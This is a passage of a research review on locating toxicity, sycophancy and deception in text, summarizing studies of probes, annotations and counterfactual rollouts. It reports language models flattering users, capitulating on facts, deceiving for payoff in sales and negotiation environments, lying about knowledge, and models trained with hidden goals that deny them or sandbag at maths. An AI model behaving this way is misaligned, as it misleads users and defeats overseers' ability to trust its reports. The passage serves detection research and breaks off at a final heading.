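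ToxiREX contains Reddit threads in six languages, and its annotators read each comment together with the ones before it. They first decided whether the comment might be toxic. If so, they said whether this was only because of inappropriate words, such as slurs or name-calling. If not, they wrote down the comment's main implication and marked the words that expressed it.

In a thread about a Pride parade in Warsaw, one user asks why Ukrainians think it is okay to protest in a country that isn't theirs. The annotators read this as an accusation that Ukrainian refugees are behaving badly, and marked the words about taking part in a protest in someone else's country. Those words identify the behaviour being criticised, but they could also appear in a neutral news report, so the marked span alone would not reveal the toxicity.

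People and models often mark different words in such comments. Schouten and colleagues measured the overlap between the annotators' choices and GPT-4o's with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens both marked by the number either marked. The index ranged from 0.18 in English to 0.29 in Turkish. Part of the reason is that a comment can have several implications. GPT-4o's account of the implication matched at least one annotator's in only 23 of 47 sampled English comments.

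The annotators also differed among themselves, with kappa averaging 0.42 for whether a comment was toxic and only 0.24 for the type of implication. But when they reviewed the same 47 comments, they accepted many of the differing answers as equally correct. After they also fixed their errors, their answers to each question about the implication were identical or compatible for at least 72% of the comments. The low kappa for implications therefore reflects ambiguity about which implication matters most as well as real disagreement.

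Whether a comment is implicitly toxic can also depend on facts outside the comment. In the ToxiREX scheme, a positive claim about a group, such as that white people invented civilization, counts as toxic only if an expert would reject it. To label that example, an annotator has to know some history as well as read the comment.

### Conversational context

A comment's toxicity can also depend on the message it answers. "Keep the hell out" looks hostile, but it is harmless as a reply to someone who asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". This example comes from Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*. They took 10,000 comments that ten raters had judged without seeing the previous post, and showed them with that post to five new raters.

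When raters could see the previous post, the share who called the comment toxic fell in 24.3% of cases and rose in 9.6%. In one case, 70% of the original raters called a comment toxic because it accused someone of bigotry and racism. None of the new raters did, because they could see that it answered a complaint about foreigners coming over to destroy the environment. For another comment, which called someone a tattle-tale, the share rose from 37% to 80%.

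The overall label of toxic or non-toxic stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments. This figure may understate how much context matters for toxic comments, because the sample was random and raters unanimously judged the vast majority of it harmless. However, some of the scores would have changed even without context, since the two groups contained different people. One previous post is also very little context. A chatbot's reply always follows a prompt, in which the user may have asked it to translate an insult or write a villain's dialogue.

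### Toxicity in what models write

With a model's output, researchers can also look for the point at which the toxicity begins. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, do this as the first step of a method for editing a model's weights. They score the text with Detoxify, a classifier that its developers trained on online comments. If φ is the toxicity score from 0 to 1, and y₁…yₜ are the first t tokens of the continuation, the onset is

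t* = the first t for which φ(y₁…yₜ) > 0.1

The token that pushes the score over the threshold may only complete a phrase that was already becoming toxic. The researchers therefore remove each of the last five tokens in turn and attribute the toxicity to the one whose removal lowers the score most.

The method then tries the model's 30 most probable tokens at that position and lets the model continue from each. Some alternatives lead to text above the threshold and others do not. The method edits the weights so that the most probable safe token outranks the leading toxic ones, then has the model write the whole continuation again. It keeps the edit only if the toxicity of the full text does not rise by more than 0.02. It checks the full text because the model may avoid one toxic token and then write another later. The method can repair up to 15 positions in one continuation.

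Hsu and colleagues used a few dozen prompts to edit five small models, from GPT-2 to models with 3 billion parameters. On 1,886 other prompts related to gender and sex, average toxicity fell by 71% to 94%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most about 20%. Changing the model's choice at a few positions can therefore prevent much of the toxicity that the Detoxify classifier detects.

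This result does not show that all the toxicity was in those tokens. When the method tests an alternative, the model also rewrites everything after it, so a harmless-looking token could count as responsible because of the text it led to. The five-token window also excludes any earlier cause from the search. And since the experiment used Detoxify to locate the tokens, accept the edits and measure the results, it cannot show whether people would have marked the same tokens or found the new text acceptable.

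There is little direct evidence on whether the findings from human comments hold for current models. The FORGE models are small, and the model-written 40% of TRuST's test set comes from GPT-3. Atil and colleagues found that detectors were about 20% more accurate on the GPT-3 texts than on the human ones, perhaps because texts from a single model are more alike. The newer annotations made for the neuron-rescaling method CANS don't resolve this question either, because every toxic response had to have a marked span.

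The strong results for word lists probably carry over least from comments to model responses. They depend on a few common insults, which developers train their models to avoid, so more of the remaining toxicity is likely to be implied or to depend on the prompt. Localization may carry over better, because responses are often much longer than comments. A sentence that makes up an entire comment would be a short span in a page-long answer, where a reader could mark it even if none of its words were offensive.

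## Sycophancy

Some forms of sycophancy are much easier to see in the text than others. Flattery usually takes recognizable words. When a model gives in on a fact, a reader can often mark the sentence where it does so, but only by comparing that sentence with the user's claim and the truth. When a model accepts a user's framing of a situation or leaves out a correction the user needed, there may be no sentence to mark. A single sycophancy score can combine all of these behaviours and end up measuring mainly flattery.

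### Flattery without agreement

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, produced responses with graded amounts of sycophancy. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 prompts in which someone describes themselves and then asks a multiple-choice question, usually about a matter of opinion. The model first wrote a neutral answer. It then rewrote the answer three times to be more sycophantic each time, and separately three times to be less so. Another language model rated all 175 responses on seven attributes from 0 to 4. The average ratings for four of the attributes, at five of the seven levels, were:

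| Attribute | Least sycophantic (−3) | Neutral | +1 | +2 | Most sycophantic (+3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Belief conformity | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Failure to correct | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Flattery rose by an average of 0.85 points per level and belief conformity by only 0.15. In the two most sycophantic versions, the model conformed less to the user's beliefs than in the neutral one. A judge that scored overall sycophancy from −10 to 10 still gave those two versions 9.9 and 9.5, compared with 6.0 for the neutral version, so the overall score rose with flattery.

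The rewriting method probably exaggerates the difference. The model was asked for more and more sycophancy, and it produced salutations such as "Most Illustrious Leader", which are rare in ordinary use. Failure to correct false claims also could not vary much, because opinion questions contain few of them. The experiment shows that flattery can increase a great deal without an increase in agreement, but it does not show how often the two occur together in real conversations.

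The same imbalance affected the detector that Bohacek and colleagues built. They looked for features of the model's activations that became steadily stronger across the levels. The combined strength of these features had a correlation of 0.75 with flattery but only 0.03 with belief conformity, below the average of 0.11 for random sets of features. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the features track sycophancy and not surface style. But the features do not track belief conformity or failure to correct, the two attributes closest to the usual definition of sycophancy. A classifier using the features could tell the −3, neutral and +3 versions apart with 98% accuracy, but it might miss a response that agrees with a false claim in a sober tone.

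### Giving in on a fact or an opinion

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies capitulation separately, using conversations in which the user pushes back. The user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and a scripted reply corrects the claim or takes a more neutral view. The user then objects with a stock phrase such as "No, that's false", and the model being tested writes the next reply. That reply counts as sycophantic if the model accepts that the user was right or adopts the opinion as its own.

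Word counts alone identified the sycophantic replies almost as well as probes on the model's activations. The scores are AUROCs:

| Model | Type of claim | Word count | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Fact | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fact | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Capitulation looks nearly as lexical as flattery on these scores, but the design favours word counts. Before training either classifier, the researchers had GPT-5-mini cut each reply off after the statement of the model's position, with instructions to remove any later text about the subject of the conversation. One shortened reply was "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" followed by an apology. In a full reply, a word count would have to pick up the same signal among paragraphs of explanation.

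The user is also wrong in every factual conversation, so a classifier only has to recognize agreement. In ordinary use, a model should sometimes apologize when the user catches a real mistake, and that apology might use the same words as a sycophantic one. Including conversations where the user is right, as Bajwa and Poesio did, would make the task harder for a word count, which doesn't measure whether the user's claim is true.

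A probe trained to detect capitulation on facts may not work for opinions, or the reverse. In Llama, the probe trained on facts scored only 0.61 on opinions, and the one trained on opinions scored 0.70 on facts. In Gemma, the corresponding scores were 0.91 and 0.87. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds of capitulation similarly and Llama does not, although they acknowledge that remaining differences between the datasets could contribute.

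Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, also isolated the most relevant part of each response, to compare the neurons involved in sycophancy across 23 models. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a user's message and one response at a time, and asked it to copy out the continuous passage that most directly expressed a stance on the user's claim, leaving out polite formalities, hedges and filler. The data were 3,480 pairs of truthful and sycophantic responses, and the method returned a passage for 6,678 of the 6,960 responses (96%).

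That figure is weak evidence on whether sycophancy sits in a span. The instructions were written as if every response contained a suitable passage, and an extraction succeeded if the copied text appeared word for word in the response. The success rate was almost identical for truthful and sycophantic responses, which would be expected if most replies to a claim include a verdict that can be quoted. The passages can also mix flattery with giving in to the user's claim. In one of the two worked examples in the instructions, the model copies "You make an incredibly brilliant point!" along with the statement that the sun revolves around the earth. Neurons that respond to such passages could be responding to either.

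### Where reasoning turns towards the user's answer

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko searched for the earlier sentences that lead to a sycophantic verdict, using four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were Llama and Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was Falcon-H1R-7B.

The questions came from a multiple-choice science exam. Adding only "I think it's X" to a question did not reliably make the models choose X, so Claude Opus 4.5 wrote longer conversations in which the user first describes a worry or a personal connection to the topic, then asks the question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. A model that passed this filter with 60% accuracy would still often be wrong without any pressure, so some of the answers counted as sycophantic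 may be ordinary mistakes.

The main analysis used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 509 conversations, of which 101 ended in a sycophantic answer and 408 in a correct one. It sampled 20 new continuations from each sentence boundary and counted a sentence as a strong anchor if it changed the share of correct answers by at least 0.5. Strong anchors appeared in 87% of the sycophantic traces and 13% of the correct ones. The sycophantic anchors clustered near the start of the reasoning, while those that led to correct answers were spread more evenly.

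Duszenko concludes that sycophantic reasoning depends on individual sentences, while correct reasoning is distributed over many steps. Part of this contrast may come from where the traces start. About 80% of these conversations ended correctly, so the typical trace probably began with a high chance of a correct answer. A sycophantic trace has to lose that advantage somewhere, but a correct trace has little left to gain and can't rise by 0.5 if it starts at 0.8. The 87% figure is still informative, because the loss could have come in many small steps instead.

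Many sycophantic anchors turned the model towards the wrong answer only for a while, although the word "anchor" suggests that the model stays committed afterwards. Duszenko found 1,462 of these sentences, each of which lowered the share of correct answers by at least 0.5. The share cannot fall by more than 1 between the start and end of a trace, so any falls beyond that must be offset by recoveries. If all the anchors lie in the roughly 88 sycophantic traces that contain a strong anchor, each trace has about 17 on average, and their falls add up to more than 8. The share must then have recovered by more than 7 in total along the way. Even if the anchors were spread over all 509 traces, the falls would total at least 1.4 per trace on average, which still requires some recovery.

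The paper's main example shows such a recovery. A user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami asks which geological events are most common at the boundaries of tectonic plates, and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, by about 220 to 1. In its fifth sentence it mentions the village and writes that it is leaning towards the user's answer, which it then favours by 11 to 1. In the next sentence it writes that earthquakes and volcanoes are "definitely related", and the odds return to about even, so the fifth sentence had a large effect but did not settle the outcome.

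Many anchors would be hard to recognize from their wording. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted them into six types, and the largest, at 41%, was plausible but incorrect reasoning. Open deference to the user's answer made up only 22%. One example from the largest group is that bacteria are everywhere, from the deep ocean to hot springs, which is roughly true and reveals nothing about the user. The percentages are only a rough guide, because Claude was told that every sentence was a sycophantic anchor and had no option to label any innocuous.

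Word counts still picked up some of the difference between anchors that led to sycophantic answers and those that led to correct ones. When the threshold for an anchor was lowered to 0.2, they reached 72–77% accuracy on all four models. The probe beat them by 15 points on the Llama model, where it reached 92%, but trailed them by 9 points on Falcon, where it reached 67%. On the two Qwen models, the methods were within 3 points of each other. A rule based only on the word "user" did little better than chance, at 50–56%, even though the word appeared ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones.

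Duszenko suggests that Falcon may store the relevant information in a part of its architecture that the probes did not read. This is possible, but the probe results also vary between experiments. At the threshold of 0.5, Duszenko reports two accuracies for each model on what appears to be the same comparison, and they differ by 4 to 6 points. Such variation could more easily explain the 9-point deficit on Falcon than the 15-point lead on the Llama model.

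### How much the prompt decides

Duszenko also argues that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it, because probes detected it less accurately at the last token of the prompt than at the anchor. However, some accuracies at the end of the prompt were well above the 50% expected from guessing. The last column below shows how far accuracy exceeded 50% at the end of the prompt, as a share of how far it exceeded 50% at the anchor.

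| Model | End of prompt | Anchor | Share already present |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 22% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 55% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 68% |

In three of the four models, more than half of what the probe could detect at the anchor was already detectable before the model started writing. The true share could be higher, because a simple probe on one token may miss information that the model can use. These results are more consistent with the prompt changing how likely sycophancy is than with it having almost no influence.

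The fresh continuations are better evidence that the prompt does not determine the outcome. The share of correct answers can fall by 0.5 only if it was at least 0.5 beforehand, so in most of the Llama model's sycophantic traces, at least half of the continuations from some point in the reasoning still ended correctly. Sampling from the start of the reasoning would test this more directly, because nearly all continuations of a given conversation would end the same way if the prompt determined the outcome.

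Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, examined which parts of a prompt have this influence. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question, the credentials of one or two invented experts, and a claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. They tested five 8-billion-parameter models on 855 combinations of question and wrong claim, in six arrangements. The models responded with a single letter, so all the tokens they scored were in the prompt.

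They used integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly each token pushes the model towards its answer. If A is the total positive score of the tokens about the expert and Q is that of the tokens in the question, the Authority Share Index is

ASI = A / (A + Q)

The index was higher for sycophantic answers than for correct ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement. In four of the five models, the claim also accounted for a larger share of the expert's influence when the model agreed with the expert than when it did not, so the claim seems to matter more than the credentials. Placing the claim last in the prompt raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 3 to 10 percentage points.

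The main result follows partly from how the index is defined. If the expert says the answer is A and the model chooses A, the expert's claim can push towards the model's choice. If the model chooses B, the claim probably pushes against that choice, and the index ignores negative scores. Almost any model that uses the claim would therefore show a difference between these cases.

Nguyen and colleagues then used the highest-scoring tokens to build a change to the model's activations, which lowered sycophancy in all 30 cases, from 96% to 25% in the best case. The best results for four of the five models were 24% or 25%. With four options, a model guessing at random would match the expert's wrong answer 25% of the time, so these rates do not show that the models went back to answering correctly.

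### Accepted framings and missing corrections

Some sycophantic responses contain no particular words that a reader could mark as capitulation. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* gives an example in which a user says that an interview went well, concludes that they are obviously the strongest candidate, and asks whether to request the top of the salary range. The sycophantic reply repeats the user's premise, so a reader could mark that sentence. But a reply that only explained how to word the request would accept the same premise without stating it, and every sentence in it could be good advice for someone who really was the strongest candidate.

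Definitions of sycophancy differ on whether a weakened correction counts. In one of the conversations from Baez and colleagues, a user rejects a correct account of the Christian doctrine of original sin. Gemma replies that it understands the user disagrees and that it is good to question beliefs. This counts as non-sycophantic because Gemma does not say that the user was right. But the part of the reply that the researchers kept does not defend the correct account, so a definition that included weakened corrections might label it sycophantic.

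A pilot tested whether people could consistently apply the three-condition definition from *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. Three annotators, two of whom had helped write the paper, read 48 invented exchanges, judged each condition separately and then chose a final label.

| Judgement | Agreement between pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| User cue (such as a stated belief) | 80.6% | 0.46 |
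| Shift towards the cue | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| Damage to epistemic integrity | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| Final label | 86.1% | 0.67 |

Surprisingly, the annotators agreed least on the user's cue, which is in the prompt, even though the damage sounds like the most subjective judgement. This is partly because at least 30 of the exchanges contained a cue by design, so annotators would often agree by chance, which lowers alpha. The figures imply an expected disagreement of about 0.36 for the cue and 0.45 for the damage. With an expected disagreement of 0.45, the cue's alpha would have been about 0.57, still the lowest of the four judgements. Cues can also be implicit, and it may be hard to tell whether someone is asking for an opinion or for reassurance.

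The differences between these alphas are very uncertain because there were only 48 exchanges and so few annotators. The alphas also measure agreement on yes-or-no judgements, not on locations in the text. Annotators had to identify evidence for the cue and the shift, but for the damage they named what had suffered, such as the expression of uncertainty or the coverage of alternatives, and gave a short reason. This suits omissions, which can damage a response without leaving anything to highlight.

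Larger datasets for accepted framings also label a verdict or a whole response. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) uses three from ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark of social sycophancy. In the first, a model must agree or disagree with 3,777 statements that contain unsupported assumptions. The second contains forum posts by people asking whether they behaved badly. Other users had decided that all of these posters had, so siding with the poster counts as sycophantic. The third contains 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, and a GPT-4-based judge classified each response to them by whether it endorsed the user's framing. The judge matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 500 responses (kappa 0.73), so it could usually recognize an accepted framing without having to locate it in the response.

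Huang and colleagues also presented each situation in eight ways, for example with the user sounding confident, distressed or eager for reassurance. They scored each situation by the share of response pairs with different labels. If two of the eight responses are sycophantic, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, and the score is 0.43. Across nine open models, emotional pressure and requests for validation often increased sycophancy, while an instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it.

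Comparing versions in this way can reveal that a model has accepted the user's framing even when no particular words in the response show it, because the model's judgement changes while the facts stay the same, but it misses sycophancy that is present in every version. On the requests for advice, Huang and colleagues found that the models endorsed the user's framing under most wordings, including the neutral one, so a model could get a low sensitivity score by being sycophantic nearly all the time.

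## Deception

A reader needs the user's claim, and usually the facts, to recognize a sycophantic reply. Deception also depends on what the speaker believes, which is harder to observe. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of two people who write the same argument that the Earth is flat. The text is wrong but honest if its writer believes it, and deceptive if its writer believes the Earth is round. By this definition, even a correct sentence can deceive, as when someone who thinks the Sun circles the Earth writes that the Earth circles the Sun to seem educated.

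Researchers can't rely on a model's own account of what it believes, so they need indirect evidence. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation clearly establishes it, for example in a search result the model has just read; the model reliably states it once researchers remove an incentive to say otherwise; or the model's training required learning it. If a model contradicts something the conversation has established, the transcript alone is enough to identify the falsehood. Otherwise, the same transcript can be a lie from one model and honest from another, depending on what each believes.

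### A seller who says only true things

Suppose a used car was in a serious collision two years ago. A buyer asks what condition it is in, and the seller gives one of two replies:

| Reply | Seller knows of the accident | Seller does not know |
|---|---|---|
| "It has never been in an accident." | lie | honest mistake |
| "It passed its inspection last month and has never broken down." | misleading truth | honest answer |

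A reader who knows the car's history can mark "never" in the first reply as false, but can't tell from the text whether it is a lie or a mistake. The second reply contains nothing false, but the seller's choice of facts leaves the buyer with a false belief. The same words would be a good description of a car that had never been in an accident.

Neither statement in the second reply is wrong, but replacing either with one about the accident would fix the reply, as with the two clauses of the post about the empty house. If the buyer had asked directly about accidents, a reader could see that the reply avoids the question, even without knowing the car's history.

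Much of the research on lie detection leaves out true statements that mislead. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude them and look only for statements that the model believes to be false.

### What people's words give away

Psychologists began looking for words associated with lying in the 1970s. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a meta-analysis of this work. Self-references, negative emotion words and lexical diversity (the share of distinct words in a text) had each been examined in at least 22 comparisons, and none was related to deception. Exclusive words, such as "but", "except" and "without", had an effect of 0.31 across 20 comparisons. Generalizing terms such as "always" had a slightly larger effect, but only four studies had examined them.

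An effect of 0.31 means that the averages for liars and truth tellers differ by about a third of a standard deviation. If the counts were normally distributed, a detector using only exclusive words would correctly pick out the lie from a random pair of one true and one false statement about 59% of the time. The direction of the effect is also unclear. Vrij and colleagues write that liars used more exclusive words, but the effect has the opposite sign to the one for generalizing terms, which they also say liars used more. Earlier research cited by Velutharambath and colleagues found that liars use fewer exclusive words, perhaps because drawing contrasts takes mental effort.

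Assessments of the whole statement do better. In one procedure, trained experts check a statement for 19 features, such as the amount of detail, references to places and times, and unexpected complications. Across 39 studies of adults, the total score had an effect size of 0.55, which means that a true statement would score higher than a false one in about 65% of pairs. The individual features had average effect sizes of 0.29 or less.

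Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment close to the car seller's case. Everyone carried out the same mission, but the liars had to leave one part out of an otherwise truthful report. They also gave fewer details than the truth tellers about the parts that both groups reported truthfully, apparently because they wanted to keep their stories simple. The omission therefore left a trace in the rest of the account, although the researchers could detect it only by comparing groups who had done the same thing. A language model may not leave a similar trace, since a long story is not obviously harder for it to maintain than a short one.

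### Texts that contradict the writer's beliefs

Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that earlier successes in detecting deception came from the way researchers had collected the texts. They built three new collections, called DEFABEL, in which the label depends only on the writer's belief. For the first, which has 1,031 texts, Germans wrote persuasive arguments for assigned statements, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and then reported whether they believed the statements.

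Arguing for a claim can make people start to believe it, so the researchers changed the procedure for the other two collections. Participants chose the statement they believed most strongly and explained why. After reading that their arguments would appear in a public forum, they wrote one for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. This gave 968 texts in German and 804 in English, half honest and half deceptive.

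None of the word and style cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. Some cues did in four older English datasets, but the correlations were weak and inconsistent. For example, a score for "authentic" language correlated with honesty in two datasets of opinions, but with deception in a dataset of everyday statements and one of personal plans.

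Classifiers showed the same contrast. Simple classifiers and a fine-tuned language model reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8 on unseen topics in one of the opinion datasets, but on DEFABEL they stayed close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Chat models given a simple prompt classified most of the DEFABEL texts as truthful, and larger models did little better.

The high scores on opinions may reflect a real but task-specific difference. Truthful writers in that dataset wrote more and referred to themselves more, perhaps because people have more to say about a view they hold. In DEFABEL, both truthful and deceptive texts had to be persuasive, which would reduce such a difference.

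These results don't rule out weak cues. With about 1,000 texts in each collection and a correction for testing many cues, a correlation below about 0.1 would usually not be statistically significant. The writers were also following instructions and had little to lose, so the task was more like a school debate than a lie someone chooses to tell.

### When a model commits to deceiving

A model's written reasoning offers evidence that a person's finished statement does not, because researchers can go back to any point in it and sample what would have happened next. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used such counterfactual rollouts to find where deception begins. They built five environments in which deceiving someone pays off but no instruction asks for it:

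- A card player places cards face down and announces their rank, which may be false.
- A guide who earns money for every instruction directs someone through a maze.
- A financial adviser can recommend the product that pays the highest commission but is worst for the client.
- A used-car seller has a private list of defects and answers a buyer's questions.
- A job candidate can claim to have a better offer from another company.

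The deception label follows from the state of the environment, so nobody has to judge the text. In the car environment, the model chooses an action, disclosing or concealing the defect, and writes a message to go with it. The label depends on the action, so a message containing only true statements can still count as deceptive.

For each situation, the researchers sampled several responses and kept one honest and one deceptive. They then sampled 50 continuations from each of several sentence boundaries in the reasoning. A sentence counts as a deceptive commitment point if it raises the share of continuations that end in deception by more than 0.3, about three standard errors, and as an honest commitment point if it lowers that share by more than 0.3. Measuring every sentence would have taken too much compute, so they measured 14 or 15 sentences per trace, using a search that concentrated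 on the places where the rate changed most. This produced estimated deception rates for about 1.46 million sentences, from 100,000 traces by four models.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a commitment point | Average position in the reasoning | Honest traces with a commitment point |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
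| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

Only about 35% of the deceptive traces had a clear commitment point, which came on average around three-fifths of the way through. This is much later than the sycophantic anchors that Duszenko found near the start of the reasoning, although the two studies used different tasks and thresholds.

Some of the other 65% may be cases where deception was spread over many sentences, but the size of that share also depends on how likely deception was at the start. If 80% of continuations from the prompt already end in deception, no sentence can raise the rate by 30 percentage points unless an earlier one has lowered it, while in an honest trace the rate has to fall most of the way from 80% to zero.

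The breakdown by environment fits this explanation. In the maze, 82% of Qwen-7B's deceptive traces had a commitment point, compared with 2% of its honest ones. In the job negotiation, 7% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive traces had one, compared with 82% of its honest ones. In many of the traces without a commitment point, the prompt may therefore have largely determined the outcome.

### A commitment that word counts miss

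Merrill and Srivastava then trained classifiers to recognize deceptive commitment points from the text so far. They trained on four environments and tested on the fifth, so a classifier could not succeed by learning the vocabulary of card games or car sales. The scores are AUROCs:

| Model | Best word count | Activations | Attention | Attention and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.544 | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
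| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.491 | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.728 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.482 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.708 |

Detection based on word counts was close to chance. The attention features describe which earlier parts of the text the model draws on at the end of a sentence, and how this changes from one sentence to the next. The most useful features compared attention to the current sentence with attention to earlier text.

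People could often recognise the commitment by reading the model's reasoning. Crowdworkers saw snippets that stopped just before or just after the commitment sentence, and predicted what the model would do. When the snippet stopped before the sentence, a majority predicted deception in 26% of cases and otherwise found the outcome unclear. When it included the sentence, a majority predicted deception in 79% of cases.

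In another task, workers marked the earliest sentence at which the decision was clear. They found no such sentence in about a third of responses, but when a majority agreed on one, it matched the detected sentence 97% of the time. Individual workers' choices matched the detected sentence 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the model.

A commitment to deceive can therefore appear at a specific point in a response without being tied to particular words. A sentence about hiding an oil leak and one about claiming a higher salary offer may both reveal a decision to deceive but share few words. The near-chance scores show only that the vocabulary of commitment doesn't carry over between situations; the text may still contain signs of it.

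In the car seller's case, a model might write in its reasoning that it should not mention the accident, then send the buyer two true statements. Someone would need to see the reasoning to mark that decision, since the reply alone contains nothing to mark. Marking the reasoning works only if the model writes its real decision there, which models do not always do.

The activation and attention features are too weak to use as an alarm by themselves. Commitment points in deceptive traces make up only about 1% of the measured sentences. If the scores were normally distributed, a detector with an AUROC of 0.755 that caught half of these commitment points would also flag about 16% of the other sentences, and only about one alarm in 30 would be correct.

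Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether the model's activations at the commitment sentence affect what it writes. They used the card game to choose a small set of attention heads (0.8% to 8.3% of the total), then replaced those heads' activations with ones from an honest continuation. In the other four environments, this lowered the average probability of the tokens in the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%. Changing later behaviour was harder. Shifting Qwen-7B's activations for the first 50 tokens after a chosen point reduced the rate of deception only from 63% to 52%, perhaps because the model could still return to the deceptive plan later.

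The environments may make commitment look more sudden than it usually is. The car seller chooses between two named actions, and the job candidate can select an action for claiming a higher offer. These predefined actions give the model something definite to commit to, as do the options A and B in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment. A model that gradually shifts the emphasis of a long report might show no sudden jump.

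The labels are also imperfect, because they record what the model did, not why. In the maze, the guide's prompt lists the directions that are on a shortest path, and any other direction counts as deceptive. A guide that misread the prompt would get the same label as one that gave a wrong direction to earn more money.

### The same denial, honest or not

The hardest lies to detect from text are those that use exactly the same words as an honest answer. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, includes many such lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.

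In one dataset, the model gets a question about a hazardous subject and has to say only whether it knows the answer. A denial is a lie if the model has answered the question correctly elsewhere. Llama-3.3-70B replied "I do not know the answer." 190 times, of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. No classifier that sees only the reply can tell the lies from the honest denials.

A simple rule that flags every denial of knowledge as a lie has an AUROC of 0.916 on the full dataset. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are such denials, but so are 135 of its 2,000 honest answers, which the rule wrongly flags.

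The same imbalance may explain why the benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on these lies, far below chance. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found scores of 0.12 to 0.19 for five types of probe on a Mistral model. They suggest that the model represents a denial under safety pressure in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. At least for Llama, a simpler possibility is that the probe was responding to the wording, since a detector that only ranked claims of knowledge above denials would score 1 − 0.916 = 0.084.

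Al Zami and colleagues tried to remove the effect of wording. They gave models questions the models could answer and questions nobody could, such as ones about private details of real places, and wrote the same denials after both. They took the average difference in activations between the two sets as a "knowledge direction". They tested it on lies and honest denials with identical wording (for Gemma, only the opening sentence was identical) and compared it with 1,000 random directions.

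On Llama it scored 0.79, above the threshold of 0.73 that only 2.5% of random directions exceed. On Mistral it scored 0.84 against a threshold of 0.76. It was barely above the threshold on Qwen (0.60 against 0.58) and below it on Gemma (0.59 against 0.62), where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials also answered different questions, so part of the signal could come from the questions.

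Hollinsworth and colleagues got stronger results with much more training data. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, nearly all written by other models, in which any falsehood contradicts the conversation or a well-known fact. They tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had been trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The researchers accused each version of having either its real goal or one it did not have, removed its reasoning, and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The probes separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 for five versions and 0.63 to 0.83 for the other three.

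The choice of test cases probably helped, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's reasoning and honest denials that it had not flagged. The probes were also no better than a simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as answers to the added question. That method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe. Asking the added question often revealed lies that the original exchange had not.

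The version with the lowest score had learned to underperform at mathematics. Its score rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of this behaviour, which suggests that without the example it may not have believed it had this goal. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises the same concern about many models that researchers have trained to lie. If a model doesn't hold the belief it supposedly denies, its denial is not a lie, and a detector is right not to flag it.

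### One detector for many kinds of lie

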